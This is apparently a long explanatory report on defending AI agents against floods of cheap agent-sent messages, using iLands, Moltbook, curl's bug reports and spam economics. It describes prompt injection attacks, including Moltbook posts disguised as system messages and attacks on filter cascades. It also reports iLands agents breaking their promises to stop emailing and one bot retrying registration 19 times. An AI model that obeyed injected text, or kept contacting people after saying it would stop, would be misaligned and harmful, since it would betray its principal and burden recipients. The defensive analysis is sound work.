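# Defending AI agents against floods of low-cost adversarial agents

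## What happens when cheap agents flood an agent that has to read them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that reads messages and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. A small business might give an agent its inbox and a payment card and have it answer customers, compare suppliers and book deliveries. The agent has to open mail from strangers to do this job, because some of them may become customers.

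A stranger with a modest budget can now run thousands of agents, each able to find a recipient, read about that recipient's work and send a tailored message without human help. A flood is a volume of unsolicited messages or offers larger than the recipient can read carefully. Email users have dealt with floods for decades, and many of the defences began as defences against spam. But the reader is now an agent, which may act on anything it reads and whose operator pays for every word.

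### What reading costs an agent

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word, and providers charge by the token. The context is the text the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, its notes and the message it has just opened. The context has a maximum size. An agent works in steps, and the model processes the context again at each step, usually at a discount for the part that has not changed. A long junk message therefore keeps costing money for as long as it stays in the context. The agent's reading budget is the number of messages or tokens it can afford to process in a given time.

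When an agent's context fills up, its software typically cuts the oldest material or replaces it with a summary, and either way the agent loses details. If forty sales pitches arrive on Tuesday, the agent may lose a supplier's quote it received on Monday.

Suppose an agent has the budget to read 200 messages a day and normally receives 50. One day, 5,000 junk messages arrive along with the usual 50, and the agent opens its mail in random order. It stops after 200, of which about 198 are junk. The principal has paid for a full day's reading and got almost nothing for it, a failure called exhaustion.

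The flood that morning also causes displacement, which is the harm to people who wrote in good faith. The agent has read only about two of the 50 genuine messages, so about 48 customers will get no answer. A bigger budget would help them up to a point, but a genuine message can also drop out of a crowded context after the agent has read it. A harsher filter costs less than a bigger budget but can make displacement worse, because every filter wrongly treats some genuine messages as junk (false positives).

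An attacker who sends an agent many messages needs only one of them to manipulate it. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a message so that the agent reading it treats the text as an instruction. For instance, a line at the foot of an invoice might tell the agent to forward its principal's bank details. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that resists 999 attempts in 1,000 and reads 200 hostile messages a day would have an 18% chance of failing on the first day and a better than 99% chance of failing within a month. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one message will probably resist a copy of it, but a sender can use a language model to reword each attempt cheaply.

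### Attacks, and floods that nobody planned as attacks

Some floods are deliberate. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who bombard an agent with trivial events, or with actions that need human approval, so that the victim's staff waste time reviewing them. Criminals use a similar tactic against people when they sign a victim's email address up for thousands of newsletters to bury a bank's fraud warning.

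Other senders mean no harm. The programmer Rob Pike received an unwanted thank-you note from an AI system, and Simon Willison traced it to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gave several agents computers and the goal of raising money for charity. A good deal of traffic falls between harmless and hostile. In *The future of forums is lies, I guess*, a moderator on Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, described detailed, plausible applications for accounts and strongly suspected that they were part of an automated marketing campaign.

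A flood of messages uses up the receiving agent's reading capacity just as fast whether the sender is careless or malicious. A careless operator may slow its agents down after complaints, but an attacker will not, so the remedy depends on intent.

### The iLands emails

In August and September 2026, agents from a company called iLands flooded journalists, lawyers and academics. The company's founder, Kaixin Tang, said the flood was unplanned. Users of the iLands platform create agents that have their own identities, memory and email addresses, and these agents have to cover their own running costs. Smith (2026) shared a post in which Tang gave the figures. The platform's currency is called tokens, which are different from the tokens a language model processes, and about 1,000 of them correspond to one dollar of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent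 spends about 230 a day. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state that iLands calls "Deep Rest".

An average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, and its starting balance lasts between two and six weeks. A single $20 job would keep it going for almost three months, so one buyer can pay for many ignored emails. Few agents seem to have found buyers. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an agent named Yun told the magazine Futurism that its listing had drawn no orders in 26 days and that its budget "drains with every action". Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks.

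Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received over a dozen emails from AI agents in three days, most of them offering to do his research for around $25. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, reported roughly 40 in a week. Nearly all of those opened by mentioning his research, and most then asked for money, either as a donation or as pay for work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what exposed surveillance cameras show, and to explain for a fee what an AI agent is.

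These messages were harder to dismiss than ordinary spam. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes one that named a publishing tool's competitors, criticised the way its makers presented it and offered a short memo on the problem. A reader can dismiss an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but has to read and weigh a plausible diagnosis of their own work. If many senders can produce such a diagnosis, the recipient won't have time to give each one the attention it seems to deserve.

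Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that an internal review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring. If tens of thousands of agents each have an email address, a dwindling balance and access to the public web, a campaign can arise without anyone ordering it. Each agent can arrive at the same plan independently and send a number of messages that seems modest to it.

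The company first added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed lets a recipient refuse one email or all iLands mail. When Tang apologised, three more measures were still under review: a check to stop several agents from approaching the same person, limits on sending rates, and controls to enforce a request to stop. The last measure addresses a failure that Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, where some agents promised not to write again without a reply and then repeated the offer. Antipov also reported that agents had tried to open accounts on Mastodon servers and, when administrators blocked them, sent personal appeals to be let in. One bot tried to register 19 times. On 16 September iLands displayed more than 70,000 active agents, up from about 27,000 in Tang's earlier post.

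Nobody outside the company knows how many emails those agents sent. The counts come from recipients who looked through their own inboxes, and Kgomo pointed out that estimating the total would require delivery records. The recipients were also mostly people. About the closest the episode comes to a receiving agent is one whose pitch Koebler lists, which complained that a stranger had cold-emailed it with demands for unpaid content. iLands therefore shows that a large supply of cheap senders exists, but not yet what they do to an agent that has to read their emails. Experiments, including Microsoft's test of a live agent network, provide better evidence of that.

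### What stopped one agent, by its own account

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, published two emails from agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The first agent signed its email "Tenner" and said it was an autonomous instance of Anthropic's model Claude. It had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to increase the balance to $10. Its rules prohibited borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

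Tenner reported that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". Other obstacles came first:

| Obstacle | What happened, according to Tenner |
|---|---|
| Captchas (puzzles meant to tell humans from programs) | Stopped it at four Mastodon servers, at Substack and at most servers of the forum network Lemmy |
| Reputation of the internet address | GitHub refused an address from a data centre; Hacker News let it register and then hid its posts |
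| Account age | A forum deleted a post because the account was under seven days old |
| Settlement time | Stripe, PayPal and freelance marketplaces pay out too slowly for a 24-hour deadline |
| Computing cost | Reddit's sign-up page needs a full browser, which did not fit in the server's memory |

Email was much easier. The agent set up a mail server without a domain name, a card or a phone number, and got six of its seven messages accepted. It also found a marketplace for agents that accepted, as identity, a free cryptographic key it had generated thirty seconds earlier. But the only job there that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27 to win $10.50, and the agent could not obtain the stake.

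This evidence comes from one run, reported only by the agent itself. The zero does not mean that identity checks are useless, because Tenner's rules barred it from defeating one, and it reports that it always met the other barriers first. Several of the things that stopped Tenner (a week's wait, a few dollars, a larger server) would hardly hinder a patient operator with some money, but they would hinder one who wanted ten thousand accounts by the evening. Tenner also reports that it disclosed that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and that it gained nothing by doing so, since sites refused it exactly as they refuse a program that doesn't disclose this.

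The second email came from a different agent, which had read the application forms of Lemmy servers. Of 257 servers that require an application, eight included an instruction meant only for machines. The largest of these servers tells any bot to ignore the rest of the form and answer a sum, which exposes a language model that obeys. This is prompt injection used as a defence, and as the agent noted, it catches only naive models.

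### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents post and humans watch, comes closer to a place where agents read each other's posts. It opened in late January 2026, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February.

The spam came within days. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the site's posts downloaded on 9 February and a week later. The platform had deleted 57,093 posts in that week, and 86.8% of them matched keywords for spam, chiefly messages that create cryptocurrency tokens. Accounts made 57,113 posts on 9 February alone, and the platform later removed 89% of them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found an even worse problem in a larger collection, where most posts are short pieces of code for creating such tokens. One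 forum holds 231,784 posts, of which 99.8% are transactions.

The clean-up left little spam, but commenting did not recover. Chen and colleagues found a mean of 31.7 comments per post before the spam crisis, 8.3 during it and 1.7 in the week after, when more than half of all posts got no comments. The spam may have driven readers away for good, but the site was also two weeks past a sensational launch. Chen and colleagues say that longer observation is needed to distinguish a lasting decline from an ordinary drop in interest after a launch.

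*When Agents Talk*, by the research group 10a Labs (2026), gives the best count of manipulation. It used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first two and a half weeks, and rated 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labeled "manipulative", a label that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The figure for malicious posts, 1.48% (3,378 posts), is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the model's findings in that category. These posts included attempts to steal passwords and access keys, commands for the reader's computer, and an offer of free access to a language model through a server whose owner could have read everything the agent sent.

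On 31 January, before Moltbook introduced its captcha, two accounts probably run by the same operator published 4,999 copies of a slogan within one minute. An agent reading one post per second would need 83 minutes to read them all. Later that day, the accounts published 1,884 posts containing a prompt injection, disguised as a hidden system message, that told readers to upvote and follow. 10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to, but not whether any of them obeyed.

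Moltbook also had a likely Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many independent participants. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found the same token-creating message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and they suspect that a small number of operators ran many of the accounts. By contrast, many separate users had set up the iLands agents. A recipient looking at 40 emails under 40 names has no way to tell whether a few operators or many separate users are behind them.

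The share of Moltbook's content that came from agents is disputed. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified human prompting by looking for departures from the regular rhythm at which agents post when left alone, and concluded that people drove the site's most famous stories. This changes little for an agent that can read only a limited amount, because a human with a script can fill a feed as fast as an agent can.

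### Who has to cooperate in a defence

Defences against floods differ most in how many other parties must cooperate. A principal can immediately set up triage alone, deciding which waiting messages the agent reads, postpones or discards. The principal can also make the agent harder to persuade, so that a claim gains little weight when more strangers repeat it, and can have the agent compare several offers before accepting one.

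Charging senders for attention is different because it requires their cooperation. A recipient may demand a stake, which is a deposit returned if the recipient finds the message acceptable, or proof of work, which is a computation that takes a lot of computing to perform but little to check. Either can make a flood expensive, but both also shut out honest strangers whose software doesn't support the scheme. Few senders will add that support while few recipients require it.

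Limiting identities and recording earned trust require shared institutions to issue credentials, keep histories and settle disputes about them. Action at the source has to come from the platforms, model providers and payment companies that senders depend on. For example, iLands could enforce a rule across all its agents that only one may approach a given person in a given week. Sebo could not enforce such a rule himself, but it would have spared him most of his 40 emails.

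## The cost of sending against the cost of reading

A sender who wants money keeps sending as long as the next message is expected to earn more than it costs. This holds while *p*·*v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the message pays off, *v* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of writing and delivering it. A sensible sender starts with the most promising recipients, so *p* falls as the campaign grows, and the campaign stops when *p*·*v* falls to *c*. If *c* drops to a tenth and *v* stays the same, the sender can continue to recipients who are a tenth as likely to respond.

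The recipient's cost of reading the message, *r*, is not in that inequality. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party imposes on another without paying for it. A sender will send a message that earns an average profit of one cent even if it costs the recipient a dollar. Defences have to change the terms that affect the sender's profit. Filters lower *p*, blocked payments lower *v*, and charges on senders raise *c*.

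### The ratio for three kinds of message

The ratio *r*/*c* is the number of dollars a sender can make a recipient spend for each dollar the sender spends. Model providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. This example assumes, in round figures, that both sides use a capable model that costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and that delivery costs $80 per million messages, roughly the rate for spam in 2008. It also assumes that the receiving agent always has 2,000 tokens of instructions and notes in its context.

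A templated message of 500 tokens costs almost nothing per copy to write, because the sender writes it once and sends a million copies. The receiving agent reads it and writes a 100-token decision. Before writing a personalized message, the sending agent reads 10,000 tokens about the recipient. The receiving agent may dismiss the message after reading it, or may check its claims, which takes another 20,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing. In a negotiation, each side writes 20 messages of 300 tokens and rereads the whole conversation each time.

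| Message | Sender's cost per 1,000 | Recipient's cost per 1,000 | *r*/*c* | *r*/*c* if the sender's model is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | $0.08 | $9 | 113 | 113 |
| Personal, dismissed after reading | $38 | $9 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Personal, claims checked | $38 | $84 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Negotiation of 20 rounds | $554 | $570 | 1.0 | 10 |

The template has by far the worst ratio, but it is also the easiest message to filter, and $9 per thousand is not much. In the second row, an agent can read a personal message for a quarter of what it cost to research and write, so a sender trying to exhaust the agent would spend more than its victim. That advantage disappears once the agent has to check something. In the negotiation, the two sides pay about the same, but the recipient pays more than sixty times what it would to read and dismiss a message, so a well-funded attacker would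 do best to keep the agent talking.

The last column is probably the most realistic. A sender can use the cheapest model that writes plausible text, while the recipient needs one good enough not to be fooled. Discounts for text that a model has already processed would lower the negotiation costs on both sides.

At these prices, few messages have to succeed. Sending personal messages seeking a $20 job, the kind iLands agents were looking for, covers its cost if about one recipient in 530 says yes. With the cheaper model, about one in 5,200 is enough.

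### What spam earned and what it cost everyone else

For years nobody outside the business knew *p* for ordinary spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured it by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. The researchers ran eight machines that relayed those orders, and they changed the links in some messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The recipients would have received the spam anyway.

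Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages advertised an online pharmacy, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one per 12 million messages. The shop was a copy that took no payments, so the researchers counted visits to its purchase page. The orders would have come to $2,731.88, a little under $100 each.

By that inequality, the campaign would have lost money if the advertiser had paid retail prices for delivery. Each million messages brought in about $8, of which the advertiser probably kept half after commission, while retail delivery cost about $80. Yet the spam continued. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were advertising on their own account and paid little beyond the wages of a few programmers. They estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the network's traffic, which would put its total pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day. But they warned against applying their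 rates to other campaigns, and 28 buyers is a small sample.

A second result from the same study may matter more for agents. Storm also sent about 122 million messages inviting people to open a program disguised as a greeting card or April Fool's joke. The researchers replaced the program with a harmless one, and 541 machines ran it, or one per 226,000 messages. A message was roughly 55 times more likely to get someone to run a file than to try to buy pills. A prompt injection also aims to trigger an action rather than a purchase, so the success rate of pharmacy spam is a poor guide to how often attacks on agents will work.

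Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost roughly $100 for every dollar that spammers and merchants collected. The true ratio was presumably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Filters were already in use, and Rao and Reiley note that the costs would have been much higher without firms' investment in them.

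### Herley's argument about crude messages

Many email scams used to open with an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria, which warned off almost everyone who read it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that this helped the scammers. The first email was nearly free to send, but a person had to carry on a long correspondence with everyone who replied, and most of them would never pay.

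In Herley's model, a fraction *d* of the possible targets are viable, meaning they will pay if pursued. A viable target yields a net gain *G*, and pursuing anyone else loses *C*. Pursuing everybody is profitable if *d*·*G* > (1 − *d*)·*C*, or *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of targets are viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. If the gain is smaller, the scammer must find out who is viable before spending time on them. An absurd story does this without extra work, because sceptics don't reply, so *d* is higher among those who do. Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley's prediction that less outlandish wording would bring in more victims but less profit.

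The model also shows how a scammer's best strategy changes when an agent takes over the correspondence. In Herley's main example, the scammer's scoring method ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. Suppose 1% of targets are viable and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The scammer then makes the most money by pursuing about 34% of the viable targets and 1.3% of the rest. If an agent cuts the cost of a failure to a hundredth and the gain stays the same, the scammer does best by pursuing about 98% of the viable targets and 62% of the rest. Labour costs had protected about two-thirds of the viable targets, and the agent reduces that share to about 2%.

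Crude scam messages lose their purpose when agents make false leads cheap to pursue. Herley treats zero cost as a special case, with bulk spam as the example. If false leads cost nothing, the attacker has no reason for restraint. A scammer with cheap agents should send everyone the most convincing message it can, then use the conversation to find out who will pay.

Part of Herley's argument still holds when the scammer uses an agent. Herley points out that turning stolen credentials into cash takes people, such as the "mules" who move money out of bank accounts, and the scammer still has to pay them. The scammer also still has to screen targets before that stage, but an agent can do the screening. Herley also suggested wearing scammers down with more false leads, which worked because a fake reply cost less than the human hours it wasted. Against an agent, the defender might spend as much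 as the attacker, as the negotiation row of the table shows.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed, which weakens the theory. Crude emails may come from inexperienced scammers who copy a familiar format and mostly fail. If so, the bad writing never screened anyone. But those scammers can now use a language model to write better, so both explanations predict that crude messages will become rarer.

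### The curl bug reports

Security reports to the curl project have become easier to write but not easier to check. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion places. Strangers send the reports, and the project used to pay from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In September 2025, Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that three or four reports arrived each week and that a team of seven needed between several hours and several days to assess one.

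Writing a vulnerability report used to take effort, which discouraged people with nothing to report, but language models removed that effort. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that about 20% of submissions to curl in the first half of 2025 were AI-written junk and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk in which Stenberg said the share of real reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 contained a convincing debugging session for a function that does not exist in curl, and Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

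The project tried several mild remedies. A form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. The project also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. On 1 February 2026 curl ended its payments, which lowered *v*. It also left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports. Three days later Stenberg wrote that this might not make much difference.

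When curl returned to HackerOne in March, junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that 15–16% of submissions were now real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, and that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When someone asked what the project had done, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", crediting the tools rather than the end of the payments.

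Better reports were harder on the maintainers than junk, because the maintainers could not dismiss them quickly. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). About ten new reports arrived each day over one weekend in October and for several days afterwards (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* newsletter, 2026). That is about twenty times the rate in September 2025.

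The curl project could not ignore the reports. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that would fix 22 real flaws, including only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high in severity. From 26 October, curl required reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but saw no way to avoid it. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now asks people to explain issues briefly in their own "human voice", which takes the sender a little effort.

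On 5 November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had signed up for, reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The fix suggested in one rejected finding would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw it was meant to prevent. Nearly all the findings were useful, but the maintainers had to work for days to assess them.

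Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a calculation by the security firm Contrast Security that compares the cost of scanning with the cost of review. Scanning a large business application with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, if each took an engineer half an hour. That half hour is an assumption, and it is low compared with curl, where an issue takes hours or days.

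### Whether better AI favours the sender or the reader

Cheaper models do not by themselves favour either side. If both sides use the same models, *r* and *c* fall together and their ratio stays the same.

The recipient can cut its costs by having a cheap model screen messages for an expensive one. In the third row of the table, with the sender using the cheaper model, suppose the recipient uses that model to read everything and passes on 5% of messages for a full check. The recipient's cost then falls from $84 per thousand messages to about $5, and *r*/*c* falls from 22 to 1.3. This saving depends on the cheap model passing on the messages that need a full check.

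The best historical evidence that recipients can defend against mass sending comes from large mail providers. The popular webmail services that Kanich and colleagues tested filtered the Storm botnet's spam campaigns very well. Of nearly 41,000 hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a shared blacklist. Half of those added to the list after receiving orders to send spam were added within an hour and a half. Providers have an advantage over single recipients because they can see the same computer or link turn up across thousands of inboxes.

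Personalised messages remove much of that repetition. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) quotes researchers on political influence campaigns who argue that looking for copied text no longer works, because AI can write something new for every post. Storm already varied its messages by filling templates with words from lists, so the change is one of degree. A language model can also write a different argument for each recipient.

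The messages still repeat some claims and requests. curl received detailed duplicate reports from people who had apparently run similar tools, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, warned bug hunters that somebody else had probably found the same bug. A filter that compares requests could group messages such as the iLands appeals for money even when they share no sentences. It would work much better for a provider with millions of inboxes than for one agent.

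The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Flooded Zones Part 2* relays a report that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false. Junk reports to curl disappeared that same month, so better tools had evidently not improved everyone's reports. curl's later experience suggests that accurate messages can overwhelm a reader too.

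AI has made some checking easier for readers. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) praised the working demonstrations that now often accompany reports, which were once difficult for reporters to produce and now take "just a prompt or two". A demonstration lets the reader run a test instead of following a long argument. Readers can also use AI to find bugs before others report them. Stenberg had found more than 100 bugs in curl this way by February 2026. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used program, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that his project expected fewer reports in future because it was fixing old bugs early. A shopping agent cannot use up the supply of sales pitches in advance in the same way.

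So the reader has the advantage when a message includes its own proof or is easy to dismiss, but loses it to the sender when checking needs outside facts or judgement. Models still have weak judgement. Anthropic's scanner labelled 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only five, and a similar model screening curl's incoming reports might well have let most of the other 40 through. For now Stenberg wants a person to make the final decision. An agent that refers doubtful cases to its principal also takes up a person's time, and a minute of attention from someone whose time is worth $30 an hour costs 50 cents, about six times as much as the agent's own full check.

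## Deciding which messages to read

Fully checking a message costs about 8 cents, so an agent's principal would pay $17 a day for 200 messages and $8,400 a day for 100,000. Triage reduces this cost by running messages through a series of tests, each slower and more careful than the last, so that the early tests remove most junk before it has cost much. Most other defences also depend on triage, because a deposit or a good reputation helps a sender only if the recipient's software takes it into account.

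### A pipeline with four stages

Software first applies fixed rules, which don't require a model. It rejects messages that are malformed, too long, from a blocked address or over a sender's daily limit, and it moves messages from known correspondents to the front of the queue. These checks use very little compute, and a sender can't get past them with clever wording. But they can't distinguish a new customer from a new spammer if both write from addresses the agent has never seen.

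A classifier that needs little compute then scores the remaining messages. It is a small program that has learned from labelled examples which words and senders are typical of junk. Next, a language model reads a one-line preview of each message that passes (the sender, the subject and perhaps the opening words) and chooses which to open. The agent then loads only the chosen messages in full into its context, and checks a message's claims if it seems worth the extra work.

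Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) calls the cheap model the proxy and the expensive one the oracle, and explains that letting the proxy settle more cases by itself lowers the cost but leads to more mistakes. A sensible compromise is to let the proxy settle clear cases and refer doubtful ones to the oracle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this by sending a case to a language model when the cheap classifier's score is within δ of its decision threshold, so a larger δ means more referrals. Increasing δ past the best setting raised the error rate, although the error bars were wide.

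An early mistake in a cascade is usually final, because the better model never receives a message that the cheap one has discarded. Attackers can cause such mistakes, and they can also raise the cascade's costs. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) wrote text aimed at both the cheap model and the component that decides whether to refer a case to a better one. Their attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token costs by up to 148.9%.

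### When a message is worth reading

An agent should read a message when its expected value exceeds the cost of reading it plus the harm it is expected to do. Let *q* be the probability that the message is genuine, *W* what a genuine message is worth, *r* the cost of reading, and *H* the average harm from reading a junk message. The agent should read if

*q*·*W* > *r* + (1 − *q*)·*H*, or equivalently *q* > (*r* + *H*)/(*W* + *H*).

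Suppose a genuine enquiry is worth $5 and reading a message costs 0.9 cents, as in the earlier price example. If junk were harmless, the agent should open any message with a better than one in 556 chance of being genuine. Now suppose one junk message in ten contains an attack, one attack in 1,000 works, and a successful attack costs $1,000. The average harm is 10 cents per junk message, which raises the threshold to about one in 47. The risk of manipulation matters far more here than the price of tokens. A principal can lower *H* by limiting what the agent can do while it reads strangers' mail, for instance by withholding the payment card, and many more strangers' messages then become worth opening.

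When an agent can't read every worthwhile message within its reading budget, it should read them in order of expected value per token, highest first, until the budget is gone. This is equivalent to adding to *r* the value of whatever the agent must leave unread.

Statistical spam filters use nearly the same rule. They start with the odds that any message is genuine and, for each word in the message, multiply them by the word's frequency in genuine messages divided by its frequency in junk. If "invoice" appears in 4% of genuine messages and 1% of junk, it multiplies the odds by four. The filter then discards a message if the probability that it is junk exceeds λ/(1 + λ), where losing a genuine message is λ times as bad as delivering a junk one. With λ = 99, the threshold is 99%. The agent in the example has a λ of about 46.

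Mail that passes a spam filter goes to a person, who can delete a bad message at a glance, so *H* is small. An agent may act on what it reads, which can make *H* larger. Spam filters also usually treat all genuine mail as equally valuable, whereas an agent can give an order a higher *W* than a thank-you note.

### What happens when genuine mail is rare

Even an excellent filter can leave an agent reading mostly junk. Suppose 50 of 10,000 messages are genuine, and the filter removes 99% of the junk but also loses 2% of the genuine messages. About 100 junk messages and 49 genuine ones pass, so about a third of what the agent reads is genuine. If the attacker sends ten times as much junk, about 995 junk messages pass, and the genuine share falls to about 5%.

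The filter passes 98% of genuine mail and 1% of junk, so it multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by 98. Odds of 1 to 199 become roughly 1 to 2. If the attacker sends ten times as much junk, the starting odds drop to 1 to 1,990, and the same filter raises them to only about 1 to 20. It would have to remove 99.9% of junk to restore the old share of genuine mail. An agent that can read 200 messages a day could read everything that passed the filter in the first case. In the second, it would reach about nine of the 49 genuine messages if it read in random order.

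A second filter that also multiplies the odds by 98 would solve the problem if the two filters made unrelated mistakes, but they rarely do. A message that reads like a customer's enquiry will probably get past both. Each extra filter also blocks some genuine mail.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such filters. If only 50 of 10,000 messages were genuine, a program that threw them all away would be 99.5% accurate. *CascadeFilter* (2026) tests staged filtering of records with language models. On one set of records where one answer was rare, its system was 90.7% accurate but scored only 0.594 out of 1 on a measure that gives the rare and common answers equal weight. A buyer of a filter should ask separately for the share of junk it passes and the share of genuine messages it loses.

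### How good the cheap stages are

The 99% in that example is optimistic. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compared two inexpensive models at detecting phishing emails. Jev, which returns a probability for each of a few fixed answers instead of writing text, was right 79.67% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 76.20% of the time. Both cost between 1.5 and 3.3 cents per 1,000 decisions, which would be cheap enough for almost any flood, but neither is accurate enough to discard mail without a second check.

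*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real mail, comparing eleven systems on 231 Italian and English emails from a personal inbox that an agent was already managing. The keyword rules and earlier language model that had been labelling this mail identified the type of message correctly 28% of the time. Labelling every email an "update" would have been correct 57% of the time. Nobody had noticed the low accuracy because the agent's stored labels were its own output, and nobody had compared them with a person's judgement.

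A simple statistical classifier trained on about 200 labelled emails did much better. It took less than a millisecond per email and recognised noise with 90% accuracy, the best of any system. But it ignored 12 (18%) of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task. Gemma 4 26B, a language model that costs about 3 cents per 1,000 emails, was less accurate overall but ignored only three (4%). Its mistakes were mostly creating useless tasks and leaving noise in the inbox.

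Lucca turned this into a choice with an explicit price. The total cost of a system's mistakes is

*L* = *c*·*m* + *t* + 0.5·*d* + *n*,

where *m* counts the missed emails, *t* the useless tasks, *d* the needless drafts and *n* the noise left in the inbox, and *c* is how many useless tasks one missed email is worth. At *c* = 10, the classifier's mistakes cost 129.5 and Gemma's 99.5, and the classifier is the cheaper of the two only below 6.7. Choosing the classifier's threshold to minimise this cost brought its misses down to seven of 68 and its total to 109.5. The remaining gap between them was well within chance.

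A small language model is affordable as an early filter even during a flood, because at 3 cents per 1,000 emails it could screen 100,000 for $3. Its 4% miss rate may not hold during an attack, though, because Gmail had already filtered this inbox and only three of the 231 emails were spam. The labels also came from one person, who chose them after seeing a model's suggestions. When two other people judged which emails needed a reply, they agreed with those labels hardly more often than by chance. Which emails are worth answering depends a good deal on who owns the inbox, and a filter cannot learn one owner's preferences from other people's mail.

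A careful second look costs much more. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language models that sort security alerts, a task in which missing a real attack is the worst mistake. The best existing method missed 40.4% of attacks, while a new one missed 3.1% using 33,942 tokens and about four tool calls per alert. The new method cost about 11 cents per alert, close to the 8 cents estimated earlier for a full check of a message. Another method that cost about the same performed far worse, so the improvement came from how the new method investigated and not just from spending more.

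### Push, pull and the inbox as a set of rules

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari et al., 2026) studies triage among agents that depend on each other's answers. It distinguishes two ways for a message to reach a model. With push, which the paper describes as the current default, messages enter the recipient's context in arrival order, and the oldest drop out when the context is full. With pull, messages wait in an inbox, and rules set by the recipient determine which ones the model will read and which it will keep.

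The formal model has a few parts. At each step, an agent has a queue *Q* of waiting messages and a context *K* of retained information. Its reading budget is *b* messages per step, and *C* is the largest number of tokens that fits in its context. The inbox consists of four settings, (*R*, *M*, *d*, *V*):

- The reading rule *R* selects a set *A* = *R*(*Q*) of at most *b* messages.
- The memory rule *M* decides what stays, so the next context is *M*(*K* ∪ *A*), cut to at most *C* tokens.
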